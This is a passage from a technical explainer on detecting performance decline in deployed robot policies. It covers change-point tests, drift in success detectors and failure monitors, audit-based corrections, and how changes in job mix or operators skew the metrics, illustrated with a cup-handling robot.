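The weight $W_n$ is the logarithm of how much more likely the outcome is after the fall than before it. For a fall in the success rate from 0.9 to 0.8, a success adds $\ln(0.8/0.9)=-0.118$ to the score and a failure adds $\ln(0.2/0.1)=+0.693$, so nearly six successes are needed to cancel one failure. If the score starts at zero and the robot fails once, succeeds twice and then fails twice more, the score goes to 0.69, 0.58, 0.46, 1.15 and 1.84. An alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold.

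*Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms* (2025) explains that the score tends to drift down before a change and up after it. For the cup robot, the score moves by an average of −0.037 per episode at 90% success and +0.044 at 80%. Without the floor at zero, a good month would build up a large negative score, which new failures would have to cancel before an alarm could sound.

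A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The trade-off is easy to calculate if we divide the weights by 0.118 and round them, so that a failure adds 6 points and a success subtracts 1. The delays below assume that the score is zero when the success rate begins to fall.

| Alarm threshold in points (original scale) | Average episodes between false alarms | Average episodes to detect the fall |
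|---|---|---|
| 17 (about 2.0) | 156 | 30 |
| 25 (about 2.9) | 490 | 48 |
| 34 (about 4.0) | 1,500 | 70 |

With the highest of these thresholds, the cup robot would have a false alarm about once a week and would usually detect the fall in success rate on the same day. Reducing false alarms to one a month would increase the delay to only about 100 episodes, which is worthwhile unless each failure is expensive.

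These figures depend on knowing the robot's normal failure rate. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) simulated the same fall, in which failures rise from 10% to 20%, with a CUSUM set to allow at least 500 episodes, on average, between false alarms. The CUSUM took 44 episodes to detect the fall when it was set for the correct rates, and 497 when it was set for a rise from 20% to 30%.

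Their alternative needs no assumed rates. It splits the record at every possible point, compares the failures before and after using Fisher's exact test, and raises an alarm if the largest difference passes a threshold. It took 56 episodes to detect a fall in the success rate that came after 300 episodes, but 163 to detect one that came after only 50. Each new policy has its own normal failure rate, so a team that updates its robot every day may never collect a good baseline.

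A change in the mix of jobs can also look like a decline in performance. Gomon and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM that adjusts for each patient's risk, and the same calculation would suit a robot that does both easy and hard jobs. Suppose the robot normally fails with glass cups 30% of the time, and the alarm is set to detect the same proportional rise in the odds of failure. A failure with a glass cup then adds only 0.49 to the running total and a success subtracts 0.32, so a day with many glass cups doesn't by itself push the total towards an alarm.

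The calculations also assume that episodes are independent, but a dropped cup left on the table can cause the next failure too. *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a related problem with robots that used CUSUM and other detectors to notice changes in their surroundings. Clustered patterns made neighbouring samples alike, which could cause false alarms, so the experiments used a much stricter threshold when only the clustering changed. Clearing the table after each failure would remove some of the dependence between episodes, but not the part caused by a hot motor.

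### What rewards within an episode add

A single label per episode leaves out most of what happened. A robot with worn gripper pads might still succeed at first but need three tries to grasp each cup. A reward at every step could reveal those extra tries while the success rate is still 90%.

*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) presents a test for falling rewards. It compares a fixed policy's rewards with those from a set of reference episodes. In a plain-language summary of the work, Greenberg says these episodes could come, for example, from testing before a product goes on sale.

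Rewards at different steps are usually correlated, and some vary far more than others. The test therefore uses a weighted sum instead of the average:

$$s=\mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}X$$

$X$ is the list of rewards, $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of the reward at each step and how rewards at different steps vary together. A low $s$ raises the alarm. Suppose an episode has two uncorrelated rewards with variances of 1 and 100, and a fault lowers both by 1. The ordinary sum falls by 2, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the fall is hard to see. The weighted sum, with weights of 1 and 0.01, falls by 1.01 and has a standard deviation of about 1, so its fall is about five times larger when measured in standard deviations.

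Greenberg and Mannor proved that their test is at least as likely to detect a fault as any other test with the same false-alarm rate, provided the rewards are normally distributed and the fault lowers them equally at every step. To set the threshold, they built artificial runs with thousands of steps of healthy operation by drawing whole episodes at random from the reference set, which preserves the correlations within each episode. They chose the threshold that gave a false alarm in 5% of these runs.

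They tried the test on a simulated pendulum, a running cheetah and a walking humanoid. When they raised the penalty on control effort, the weighted tests always detected the change, usually within a few episodes. On the pendulum, a test of the average reward missed the change even when the penalty had tripled. But the basic weighted test was less reliable when the assumption of equal losses didn't hold. With a longer pendulum, some rewards fell while the most heavily weighted ones rose slightly, and the test failed. With a shorter pendulum, it could raise an alarm even though the average reward had risen. Running several tests together avoided the worst misses.

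In the cheetah task, 300 reference episodes were enough for reasonable results, and the cup robot could collect that many in a day and a half. The test adds nothing if the only reward is for success at the end of an episode. It needs rewards at each step, which on a physical robot usually come from a learned model.

More recent robot research supports the general idea. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) compares policies using measures more detailed than success or failure, and checks the evidence as results come in. Both practices reduced the number of trials needed in simulated and physical tests. However, this work is about choosing between policies, not detecting a decline in one policy's performance over time.

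### Detecting changes in the inputs

Outcome labels can be slow or costly to collect, but the robot records its camera images anyway. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, train a small network to judge which of two samples is more recent. If nothing has changed, the network can only guess. Their monitor turns its guesses into a score:

$$M_n=\frac{e^{S_n}}{(0.5+0.5e)^n}$$

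Here $S_n$ is the number of correct guesses out of $n$. The score starts at 1. Each correct guess multiplies it by 1.46, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.54. These factors average 1, so the expected score stays the same while the guesses are no better than chance. This makes the score a martingale, and a theorem guarantees that its chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the robot runs. CUSUM has no such guarantee and will eventually raise a false alarm. If the images do change, 13 correct guesses in a row are enough to take the score from 1 past 100 and raise an alarm.

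A long healthy period can delay the alarm. After 50 correct and 50 wrong guesses, the score is about 0.000006, and reaching 100 would then take 44 correct guesses in a row. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) points out that sensors usually degrade after a long normal period. It also describes a weakness of a related method, the conformal test martingale, which ranks each new observation against all earlier ones. After a change, the new observations join the comparison set, so later ones soon look normal. Newer versions use a fixed reference set instead.

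Hindy and colleagues ran several martingales at once to categorise the change. In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing along a runway, one monitor used the camera images and another used the aircraft's distance and angle from the centre line. Camera noise triggered the image monitor first, after about 15 samples, while a new airport triggered the position monitor first, after about 16. Both monitors eventually raised an alarm in either case, so the diagnosis depended on which came first. The first alarm identified the change correctly in all 100 trials of each kind. The method also distinguished image noise from a new route on a physical robot that floats across a smooth table. The researchers had designed the monitors to separate these changes, but a real robot may have a fault that nobody anticipated.

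An alarm that the inputs have changed is also weak evidence that the success rate has fallen. A new tablecloth changes every image but may not affect any grasp. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues for testing whether the error rate has risen and ignoring harmless changes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) follows the same principle. *WATCH* (2025) adapts to mild changes in the data and raises alarms only for severe ones.

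The success rate can also fall while the camera images look the same. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) includes simulated gripper-finger wear that does not show in the camera images. *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* measured how much a hardware change altered a policy's wrist-camera images. The measure ranked visual risks correctly but missed physical failures. Input monitors are most useful for explaining a decline already found in the outcomes, or for deciding which episodes to label first.

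### Finding the cause before retraining

To measure the benefit of a correct diagnosis, Hindy and colleagues tried several responses after each change and recorded the mean squared error in the aircraft's estimate of its position. The error had been 0.17 before the change.

| Response | Error with a noisy camera | Error at a new airport |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.885 | 0.771 |
| Retraining on all data equally | 0.549 | 0.430 |
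| Retraining with more weight on recent data | 0.428 | 0.225 |
| Replacing the camera | 0.175 | 0.759 |

Replacing the camera almost eliminated the error caused by a noisy camera but barely reduced the error at a new airport. Retraining on recent data was the best response to a new airport, and it also halved the error from the noisy camera. That partial improvement can hide the fault, so the broken camera stays in service.

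*Physical AI* describes a danger in retraining around worn parts. The cup robot might learn to squeeze harder as its pads wear, which would work until the pads wore further or the tighter grip broke a glass cup. When someone fitted new pads, the policy would have the wrong grip for them.

Engineers should check the machine before they collect training data. Some hardware differences can be corrected without a new part or a new policy. *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* corrects errors in commanded motion by calibrating the new robot's response against the training robot's, without changing the policy's weights.

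The logs have to contain enough to separate these causes. *Physical AI* recommends synchronised images, joint readings, motor currents, temperatures and commands, since a stopped finger could mean an obstruction, a current limit, overheating or lost communication. For the cup robot, the useful patterns might be these:

| Likely cause | Pattern in the logs | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Loose camera | Fixed marks on the table move in the image while the arm is in the same position | Tighten and recalibrate |
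| Worn pads | Cups slip after normal grasps, and the problem stays with one gripper | Replace the pads |
| Overheating | Failures rise with motor temperature and stop after a rest | Reduce the workload and inspect the motor |
| New object | Failures involve one kind of cup, on every robot | Collect demonstrations |
| Software update | Failures begin with a new version, only on robots that have it | Restore the old version |

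Averages over a fleet can hide these patterns. If 10 of 100 robots have an older gripper and their success falls from 90% to 50%, the fleet average falls by only four points. *Physical AI* therefore recommends separating results by configuration.

The configuration includes the stored settings that convert a policy's outputs into movements, which are easy to overlook. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) changed these settings while keeping the policy's weights the same. In 336 replays of recorded simulated actions, larger displacements of the movements were associated with more failures, with a correlation of 0.47. Comparing these settings takes far less time than collecting new demonstrations.

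Older work on mobile robots also logged signs of trouble short of failure. *Robot Vitals and Robot Health* (Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou, 2022) tracked progress towards the goal, jolting, speed, sensor noise and errors in the robot's estimated position. If the wheel sensors register movement but other sensors show that the robot hasn't moved, the wheels are probably slipping, which calls for a different repair than if they had stopped turning.

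*When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (2026) tests automatic methods for diagnosing sensor faults in simulated walking robots without using the policy's weights. One method identified 27 of 37 faults and another identified 33. In one group of faults, the robots walked in 71 of 96 episodes with automatic repair and 76 of 96 without it. The difference may be due to chance, but the lack of improvement is a reason to check that a repair works before relying on it.

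Failures can have a very specific cause. In a factory trial reported in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a robot inserted and soldered 324 cables and failed on two. Both times, the system's check for a completed insertion triggered too early and the loose cable came out later, so more demonstrations of soldering would not have fixed the problem.

### Measuring hours of continuous work

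Most tests reset the scene before each episode, which hides problems that build up from one episode to the next. A cup placed slightly off centre may leave less room for the next one. *Habilis-β* (2026), from Tommoro Robotics, reports that policies trained on separate episodes could do well in single trials but deteriorate quickly when they had to repeat the task.

The company therefore ran robots for an hour at a time, resetting the scene only when necessary. It counted an intervention whenever the robot ran out of time on a task or an operator had to stop it. The two measures were completed tasks per hour and mean time between interventions:

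$$\text{TPH}=\frac{N_{\text{success}}}{T/3600}\qquad \text{MTBI}=\frac{T}{K}$$

$T$ is the length of the run in seconds and $K$ is the number of interventions. On a logistics job with a physical humanoid, the company's VLA, also called Habilis-β, completed 124 tasks an hour with 137 seconds between interventions. π0.5 completed 19 tasks an hour with 46 seconds between interventions. Neither could work unattended, since even Habilis-β needed help about 26 times an hour.

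Time between interventions depends on speed as well as success rate. In simulation, Habilis-β succeeded in 78.5% of attempts and π0.5 in 47.8%, but their times between interventions were much closer, at 39 and 31 seconds, because Habilis-β attempted far more tasks per hour and so had more chances to fail. If the cup robot doubled its speed and kept its 90% success rate, its interventions per hour would also double, and engineers who watch only that number could wrongly conclude that its success rate had fallen.

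An hourly average also doesn't show when interventions happened. Twenty-six interventions spread evenly over an hour suggest that the robot is performing steadily, while twenty-six in the last ten minutes suggest that something is going wrong. To detect drift, engineers need to record the time of each intervention and compare one day with the next, because an hour is too short to reveal slow wear.

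The length of each intervention matters as well. In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), most interventions required less than 20 seconds of manual driving, and the robots moved autonomously for over 90% of the mission time. *Physical AI* recommends reporting the operator's minutes alongside interventions per scheduled hour, and counting stops and recovery as scheduled time. In the factory trial, each motor took 159 seconds on average excluding safety pauses and slowdowns, or a potential 22.6 motors an hour. The robot made 108 in about 5 hours and 10 minutes, or 20.9 an hour.

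Monitoring also has to count unfinished jobs. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulator for industrial robots, reports failed, timed-out and still-open jobs alongside completion times. If the cup robot abandoned every glass cup, its average time per completed cup might improve even though customers received fewer of the cups they ordered.

When a failure monitor decides when to call for help, the intervention rate depends on the monitor as well as the robot. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines the rate as the average share of time steps with an active intervention, and notes that it is highly sensitive to the monitor's calibration and threshold. Raising the threshold can halve the number of calls even if the robot hasn't changed. Intervention rates can therefore be compared from month to month only if the monitor and its settings stay the same.

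## How monitors and success measures themselves drift

The tests for a falling success rate assume that every label is correct. If a success detector supplies the labels, those tests receive the measured rate, $m = p\cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}$, instead of the true rate $p$. Suppose the cup robot's true success rate falls from 90% to 80%. The detector's TPR stays at 95%, but its FPR rises from 5% to 50%. On a day with 200 episodes, the counts are:

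| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 180 | 160 |
| Real successes accepted | 171 | 152 |
| Real failures | 20 | 40 |
| Real failures accepted | 1 | 20 |
| Measured success | 172 of 200 (86%) | 172 of 200 (86%) |

Failures have doubled and the measured rate is the same. A CUSUM that uses these labels has nothing to detect, however long it runs.

A detector's FPR depends on the mix of failures that occur, so a new policy can change it even if the detector stays the same. Suppose a detector checks only whether there is a cup on the tray. Before a policy update, the robot drops 19 cups a day and delivers one wrong cup. After the update, it drops 20 and delivers 20 wrong ones. The detector still rejects every dropped cup and accepts every wrong one, but its FPR rises from 5% to 50%.

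### Correcting the estimate with an audit

If we know both error rates, we can solve the equation for the true success rate:

$$p=\frac{m-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. The error rates come from an audit, in which people label a sample of cases and compare their labels with the automatic ones.

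For the cup robot, an audit after the fall would give (0.86 − 0.50)/(0.95 − 0.50) = 0.80, which is correct. An audit from before the fall would give (0.86 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05) = 0.90, so an out-of-date correction is no better than none. A smaller denominator also magnifies errors in $m$. An error of one point becomes 1.1 points in the estimate with the healthy detector and 2.2 with the degraded one.

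An audit of one policy may not be valid for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models on biology exam questions. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but it appeared 12.7 points less accurate under one automatic judge's raw labels. Correcting both models' scores with a single shared set of error rates widened this false deficit to 33 points, because the judge was much less reliable on the first model's answers. The same arithmetic applies to robots, so error rates from the incumbent's episodes could make a better candidate look worse or a worse one look better.

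Fiedler had better results with a correction called PPI++, which requires audited cases from the same model that is being measured:

$$\hat p=\bar Y+\lambda\,(m_{\text{rest}}-m_{\text{audit}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the success rate people found in the audited episodes, $m_{\text{audit}}$ is the detector's success rate for those episodes, and $m_{\text{rest}}$ is its rate for the others. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much the detector's labels count. Suppose a person labels 100 of the cup robot's 1,400 episodes in a week and finds 79 successes, while the detector accepted 85 of those 100 and 86% of the other 1,300. With $\lambda=1$, the estimate is 79% + 86% − 85% = 80%.

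A smaller $\lambda$ is better when the detector is poor, and at zero the estimate uses only the human labels. With the best $\lambda$, 100 audited episodes give about the same precision as 230 human labels alone while the detector is healthy, and about the same as 130 after it has degraded. So a poor detector makes the audit less efficient but doesn't bias the result. PPI++ can still be inaccurate: in the biology comparison it put the correct model ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses the same idea for robots, with many simulated trials in place of the detector's labels and a few matched physical trials as the audit.

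The audited episodes must be a random sample. Episodes that triggered an alarm, for instance, would contain too many failures. If the aim is only to find out whether the detector has started to miss failures, sampling from the episodes it accepted is quicker. Before the fall, 1 in 172 of these was really a failure, and afterwards 20 in 172 were. A random sample of 30 would contain 0.2 hidden failures on average before the fall and 3.5 after it, when the chance of finding none would be less than 3%.

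Auditors also need a precise definition of success, or they may overlook a wrong cup too. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) proposes one for pick-and-place tasks: the correct object must rest inside the intended container for a set time after release. People label the video without seeing the reward model's score, and their labels are never used to train the reward model. The proposed targets are an FPR of at most 2% and a TPR of at least 90%. To be 95% confident that the FPR is below 2%, auditors would have to check about 150 real failures and find that the detector had accepted none of them, and the healthy cup robot takes more than a week to produce that many failures.

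An audit can also run continuously. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* describes a monitor that combines a few human labels with many automatic ones in every round. The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original rate by more than a set tolerance. It limits the probability of a false alarm however inaccurate the automatic labels are, as long as every round includes some human labels. The experiments covered image classification, language models and telecommunications, but not robots.

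Averaging the failure rate over the whole time since deployment makes gradual wear slow to detect. If the cup robot fails 10% of the time for 90 days and 20% after that, its average failure rate takes another 90 days to reach 15%. An alarm with a tolerance of five points is unlikely to go off before then. Restarting the average every month, or with each new policy, would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

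### An automatic judge after two months

Automatic labels can also stay accurate for a long time. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) built robot stations that test policies day and night. After each episode, a vision-language model answers a question about the final image, such as whether the drawer is open, and a second policy then resets the scene. They trained each success detector on about 1,000 images, which took less than ten minutes to collect. They used a detector only if its accuracy was above 95%, and otherwise retrained it on the images it had misjudged.

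Zhou and colleagues repeated six of their evaluations, covering two policies on three tasks with 50 episodes each, after two months in which the stations had run for about 200 hours. The number of successes changed by at most three in any evaluation, and the total fell from 175 in 300 episodes to 169. The detectors' accuracy was still 96%. They attribute this stability to limits on the robot's force, which prevented damage, and to pretraining that made the models insensitive to small changes in the scene.

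This is good evidence that a learned judge doesn't have to degrade within weeks. But the conditions were favourable. Each station had constant lighting and a small, fixed set of objects, and the policies were the same both times, so the kinds of failure were probably similar. A warehouse that receives new products and new policies every month would be a harder test.

In another test, the drop in measured success reflected a real decline in performance. Zhou and colleagues evaluated one policy nine times in a row over about 11 hours. The first seven scores were steady, but success fell after about eight hours, which they attribute to overheating motors. The stations now rest for 20 minutes every six hours.

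Across six policies and five tasks, AutoEval's results had an average correlation of 0.942 with evaluations run by people. A high correlation means the two methods mostly agree about which policies are better, but the success rates can still be wrong. A judge that added ten points to the success rate people measured for every policy would have a perfect correlation. For one policy folding cloth, AutoEval counted 12 successes in 50 and the human evaluation counted 3.

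A close review of 50 episodes of moving a toy eggplant into a sink found three false successes, all linked to failed resets. If the eggplant is still in the sink from the previous episode, the final image can look like a success even if the robot did nothing. A deployed robot could have the same problem with a tray that nobody has cleared. People can catch these errors quickly, since reviewing a report on 50 episodes takes one or two minutes.

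### A failure monitor that keeps learning

Failure monitors drift as well. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, which used recordings of physical robots, a monitor with fixed weights had an AUROC of 0.62 on the task it was trained for, but only 0.536, close to chance, after an unannounced switch to another task or policy version. Moving the alarm threshold can't fix the drop, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

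The paper's own monitor, SFF, learns from the outcome of every episode. Engineers first train a small network to predict failure from the VLA's internal features. They then freeze everything except its last layer, which multiplies 130 numbers by 130 weights and adds up the results to get the failure score. After each episode, SFF recalculates the weights $\theta$. Leaving out a small term that keeps the calculation stable, it chooses the weights that minimise

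$$\sum_{k}\frac{\rho^{\,e-k}}{n_k}\sum_{c\in k}\left(y_k-\theta^\top z_c\right)^2+a\,\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

where $e$ is the latest episode, $z_c$ is the list of 130 numbers at check $c$, and $y_k$ is 1 if episode $k$ failed and 0 if it succeeded. The squared differences push the scores towards the outcomes. Dividing by the number of checks, $n_k$, stops long failed episodes from dominating. The factor $\rho$, slightly below 1, makes old episodes count for less. The last term keeps the weights near their original values $\bar\theta$ until there are enough outcomes to justify moving them. The solution is exact and doesn't require storing old episodes.

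The alarm threshold $\tau$ starts at the conformal value from successful episodes and then moves only after successes:

$$\tau\leftarrow\tau+\eta\,(A-\alpha)$$

$A$ is 1 if the successful episode triggered an alarm and 0 if it didn't, $\alpha$ is the target false-alarm rate, and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\eta=0.05$, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes balance when one success in ten triggers an alarm.

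Failures have to be left out when adjusting the alarm threshold, because an alarm during a failure is correct. In one group of simulated tasks, adjusting the threshold after every episode reduced false alarms to 0.5%, but the monitor caught only 29% of failures. When the threshold was adjusted only after successes, the false alarm rate was 8.2% and the monitor caught 94% of failures, counting alarms at any time before the episode ended.

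In simulation, a VLA called SmolVLA ran a stream of episodes in which conditions changed without notice every 60 episodes. The changes included dimmer light, recoloured objects, a moved camera, and gripper fingers with less friction. The AUROC figures below compare only episodes of the same task. As in SAFE's simulated tests, they use scores only up to the end of that task's shortest episode.

| Simulated test suite | Fixed weights | SFF |
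|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, long tasks | 0.707 | 0.736 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.698 | 0.748 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 0.781 | 0.802 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, new starting scenes | 0.719 | 0.752 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, a policy the researchers trained | 0.663 | 0.656 |

SFF helped modestly on four of the five suites and made no clear difference on the fifth. On LIBERO-Goal, a monitor that simply measured distance from familiar data did better than both, scoring 0.805.

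The gains were larger on physical robots. The researchers replayed 434 recorded runs of four VLAs, switching the task or policy version partway through each stream. After the switch, AUROC averaged 0.656 with SFF and 0.536 with fixed weights, and SFF scored higher for every VLA. Both monitors scored 0.53 in the first ten runs after a switch, but by runs 21 to 30 SFF had risen to 0.71, while the fixed monitor scored 0.51.

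A team usually knows when it has installed a new policy, and could retrain the monitor from scratch at that point. Retraining reached 0.613, so SFF's practical advantage is smaller than the comparison with fixed weights suggests. Learning also hurt performance when nothing had changed, since SFF scored 0.56 before the switch and the fixed monitor scored 0.62. The physical tests had too few calibration runs to measure false alarms. They also used only sudden switches in recorded data, so it is still unknown how SFF would handle months of wear.

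SFF assumes that every outcome is correct. To measure the effect of wrong outcomes, the researchers reversed a random 20% of those used to update the weights. AUROC fell by 0.036 on the physical recordings and also fell on all five simulated suites. On two of the four suites where SFF had helped, the loss was larger than the gain. Leaving out half of the outcomes made little difference in simulation but lowered AUROC by 0.060 on the physical recordings, where outcomes were scarcer. A drifting success detector could do more damage than random errors because it makes the same mistake every time. If it accepts every wrong cup, SFF will learn to treat delivering a wrong cup as normal.

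### What a self-adjusting threshold can miss

In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) warn that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operators' behaviour break the exchangeability that conformal thresholds rely on. They suggest adaptive calibration or refitting for long deployments. Many monitors have to adapt without outcome labels, and in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, Atarmla (2026) works out the drawbacks of doing so.

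The rule is almost the same as SFF's, except that the threshold $q$ moves after every check:

$$q(t+1)=q(t)+\eta\,(e(t)-\alpha)$$

Here $e(t)$ is 1 if there is an alarm at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Over time this keeps the alarm rate near $\alpha$ whether the alarms are right or wrong, even if the robot is getting steadily worse.

Suppose a fault makes the scores rise by $c$ at each step. To keep up, the threshold must also rise by $c$ per step on average. Its average movement is $\eta(r-\alpha)$, where $r$ is the alarm rate, and setting the two equal gives

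$$r=\alpha+\frac{c}{\eta}$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, $\eta=0.05$ and $c=0.0001$, the alarm rate is 10.2%. It is the same after 10,000 steps, when the scores have risen by 1, as after 100,000 steps, when they have risen by 10, because it depends on how fast the scores rise rather than how far. Atarmla's simulations matched the formula. For example, a rise of 0.001 per step gave the expected alarm rate of 12%. The threshold fails to keep up only when the rise reaches 0.045 per step, and the alarm rate then approaches 100%.

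A sudden fault raises the alarm rate only briefly. If the scores jump by 1 and stay there, the monitor raises 20 extra alarms in total (the jump divided by $\eta$). The alarm rate then returns to 10% even though the fault is still present, so an operator who ignored the extra alarms would get no further warning.

An alarm rate of 10.2% instead of 10% is detectable in principle. Each alarm raises the threshold and makes the next alarm less likely, so the rate fluctuates much less than if alarms were independent. Atarmla's formulas imply that a window of about 4,800 steps is enough to separate the two rates by three standard deviations, while a test that treats alarms as independent would need about 200,000. Engineers could also plot the threshold itself, which rises along with the scores. But neither method shows whether the scores are rising because of a fault or something harmless.

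Atarmla proves that some faults cannot be detected from the scores alone. Suppose a monitor must tolerate any harmless drift of up to $v$ per step, in either direction, with a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$. Then, under some conditions, its chance of detecting a fault that moves the scores by up to $2v$ per step is also at most $\alpha$, no matter how large the total change becomes. Atarmla calls these faults the blind set.

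The proof compares two situations. In the first, the cup robot's pads are wearing out, which raises the scores by $2v$ per step, while changing daylight lowers them by $v$. In the second, the pads are fine and the daylight raises the scores by $v$. The scores rise by $v$ per step in both, so any rule based on them must raise alarms equally often. Alarms in the second situation are false, so the alarm rate can be at most $\alpha$ in either. This is a worst case, and a monitor might still detect the fault if the daylight seldom changes that way. A larger $\eta$ lets the threshold follow faster drifts, so more faults can pass as normal, but a smaller $\eta$ leaves the threshold wrong for longer after a harmless change.

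These results apply to monitors that receive no outcomes. SFF does receive outcomes, and in the example they would distinguish the two situations, because cups slip out of worn pads but not good ones.

But the outcomes have to come from a reliable source. Suppose the degraded success detector labels the cup robot's episodes, and SFF correctly raises an alarm in each of the 20 episodes with a wrong cup. The detector labelled all 20 as successes, so SFF counts these alarms as false. They make up 11.6% of the 172 accepted episodes, above the 10% target, so the threshold rises until some of the correct alarms stop. SFF cannot detect this error from the labels, but a small audit of accepted episodes would catch it.

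### Changing jobs and operators

Even with perfect labels, a change in the mix of jobs can still look like a decline, and it can also hide one. *Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies* (2026) distinguishes the average over episodes from the average over tasks, and the two can differ whenever some tasks have more episodes than others. Suppose the cup robot handles both plastic and glass cups:

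| | Success with plastic | Success with glass | Share of glass cups | Overall success | Success at the original mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original period | 95% | 70% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| More glass cups | 95% | 70% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Fewer glass cups, worse robot | 93% | 65% | 5% | 91.6% | 87.4% |

In the second row, the overall rate falls by ten points even though the robot hasn't changed. In the third, the robot gets worse at both jobs while the overall rate rises. Calculating every period's rate with the original mix of jobs gives the right answer in both cases, as long as the robot still handles enough of each kind of cup to measure.

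The mix of easy and hard starting positions can also vary within a job. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) reports that choosing a different small set of test scenes could reverse the apparent ranking of two robots.

The people who test a robot influence which scenes it faces. In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) had the same policies evaluated on two tasks by testers who had collected the training data, testers who had never seen the task before, and testers who had developed the policies and wanted a good result. The developers got higher success rates. A plot of where they had put a box showed that they had found the positions where the robot usually succeeded and kept using them. The results from testers new to the task were the least stable.

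A similar change could happen in a workplace without anyone meaning to cheat. Staff who get tired of picking up dropped cups may learn to put each cup where the robot grasps it best. The success rate then rises, but falls again when a new shift starts. Yakefu and colleagues overlay a reference photograph on the live camera image and have the tester move the objects until the two match. This gave more stable results than relying on experienced testers. Customers won't position objects this carefully, but a team could run a few such tests every week alongside the normal work.

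Intervention rates depend even more directly on people. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Everyone watched the same recorded behaviour until they chose to step in. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the intermediate and experienced groups, who gave the robot more time to solve the problem itself. Only five participants were experienced. Each person could intervene only once per tunnel, so the study measured when people intervened, not how often.

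The timing of interventions can still change their rate if a robot often recovers without help. Suppose the cup robot hesitates in 40 of its 200 daily episodes, and in 30 of those it recovers within ten seconds. An operator who waits 15 seconds will intervene 10 times a day, while one who steps in immediately will intervene 40 times. If the team counts interventions as failures, the success rate will be 15 percentage points lower with the second operator. Early interventions also prevent the team from learning whether the robot would have recovered.

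Recording who was on duty lets engineers compare each operator's rate from month to month, but that is not enough if operators are becoming more patient as they gain experience. To check for this, a team could borrow the design of the tunnel study and show its operators the same few recordings every month, noting when each would have stepped in.

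## Updating the reward model after deployment

An audit can show that a success detector has begun to accept wrong cups, but every policy that trains on its scores will keep learning from those errors until someone corrects the detector. Engineers can retrain the reward model on new episodes, or they can keep its weights fixed and translate unfamiliar scenes into ones that it already scores accurately.

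### What general reward models do

A general reward model covers many robots and tasks. It takes a video of the robot and a written instruction and returns a score. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models that score a whole episode from 1 to 5 according to how it ends. If the instruction is "put the cup on the tray", an episode in which the cup never moves gets a 1, and one that ends with the cup on the tray gets a 5. A score of 4 means the robot missed one minor requirement, and 3 means it missed several requirements or a major one.

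They chose five levels after an experiment in simulation. Policies trained with a learned progress score did nearly as well as those trained with the simulator's success signal, but policies trained with a learned success-or-failure score did much worse.

Most robot recordings show successes, so they contain few examples that deserve a low score. Lee and colleagues therefore turned successes into failures by keeping a video and changing its instruction. For example, a robot that puts a pepper in a pot earns partial credit for "place pepper in the shelf" and none for "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut successful videos short and added recordings of real failures that people had scored. The resulting training set had 45,072 examples. Without the artificial failures, the average error of the smaller of their two models rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

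The RoboReward evaluation covered 22 models and 2,831 episodes, using task descriptions that did not appear in training. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error, 0.67 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini came second with 0.69, although it had helped generate the labels, which may have favoured it. The competing models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. People checked every test label and discarded the ones they disagreed with, which probably removed some of the ambiguous endings that a working robot would produce.

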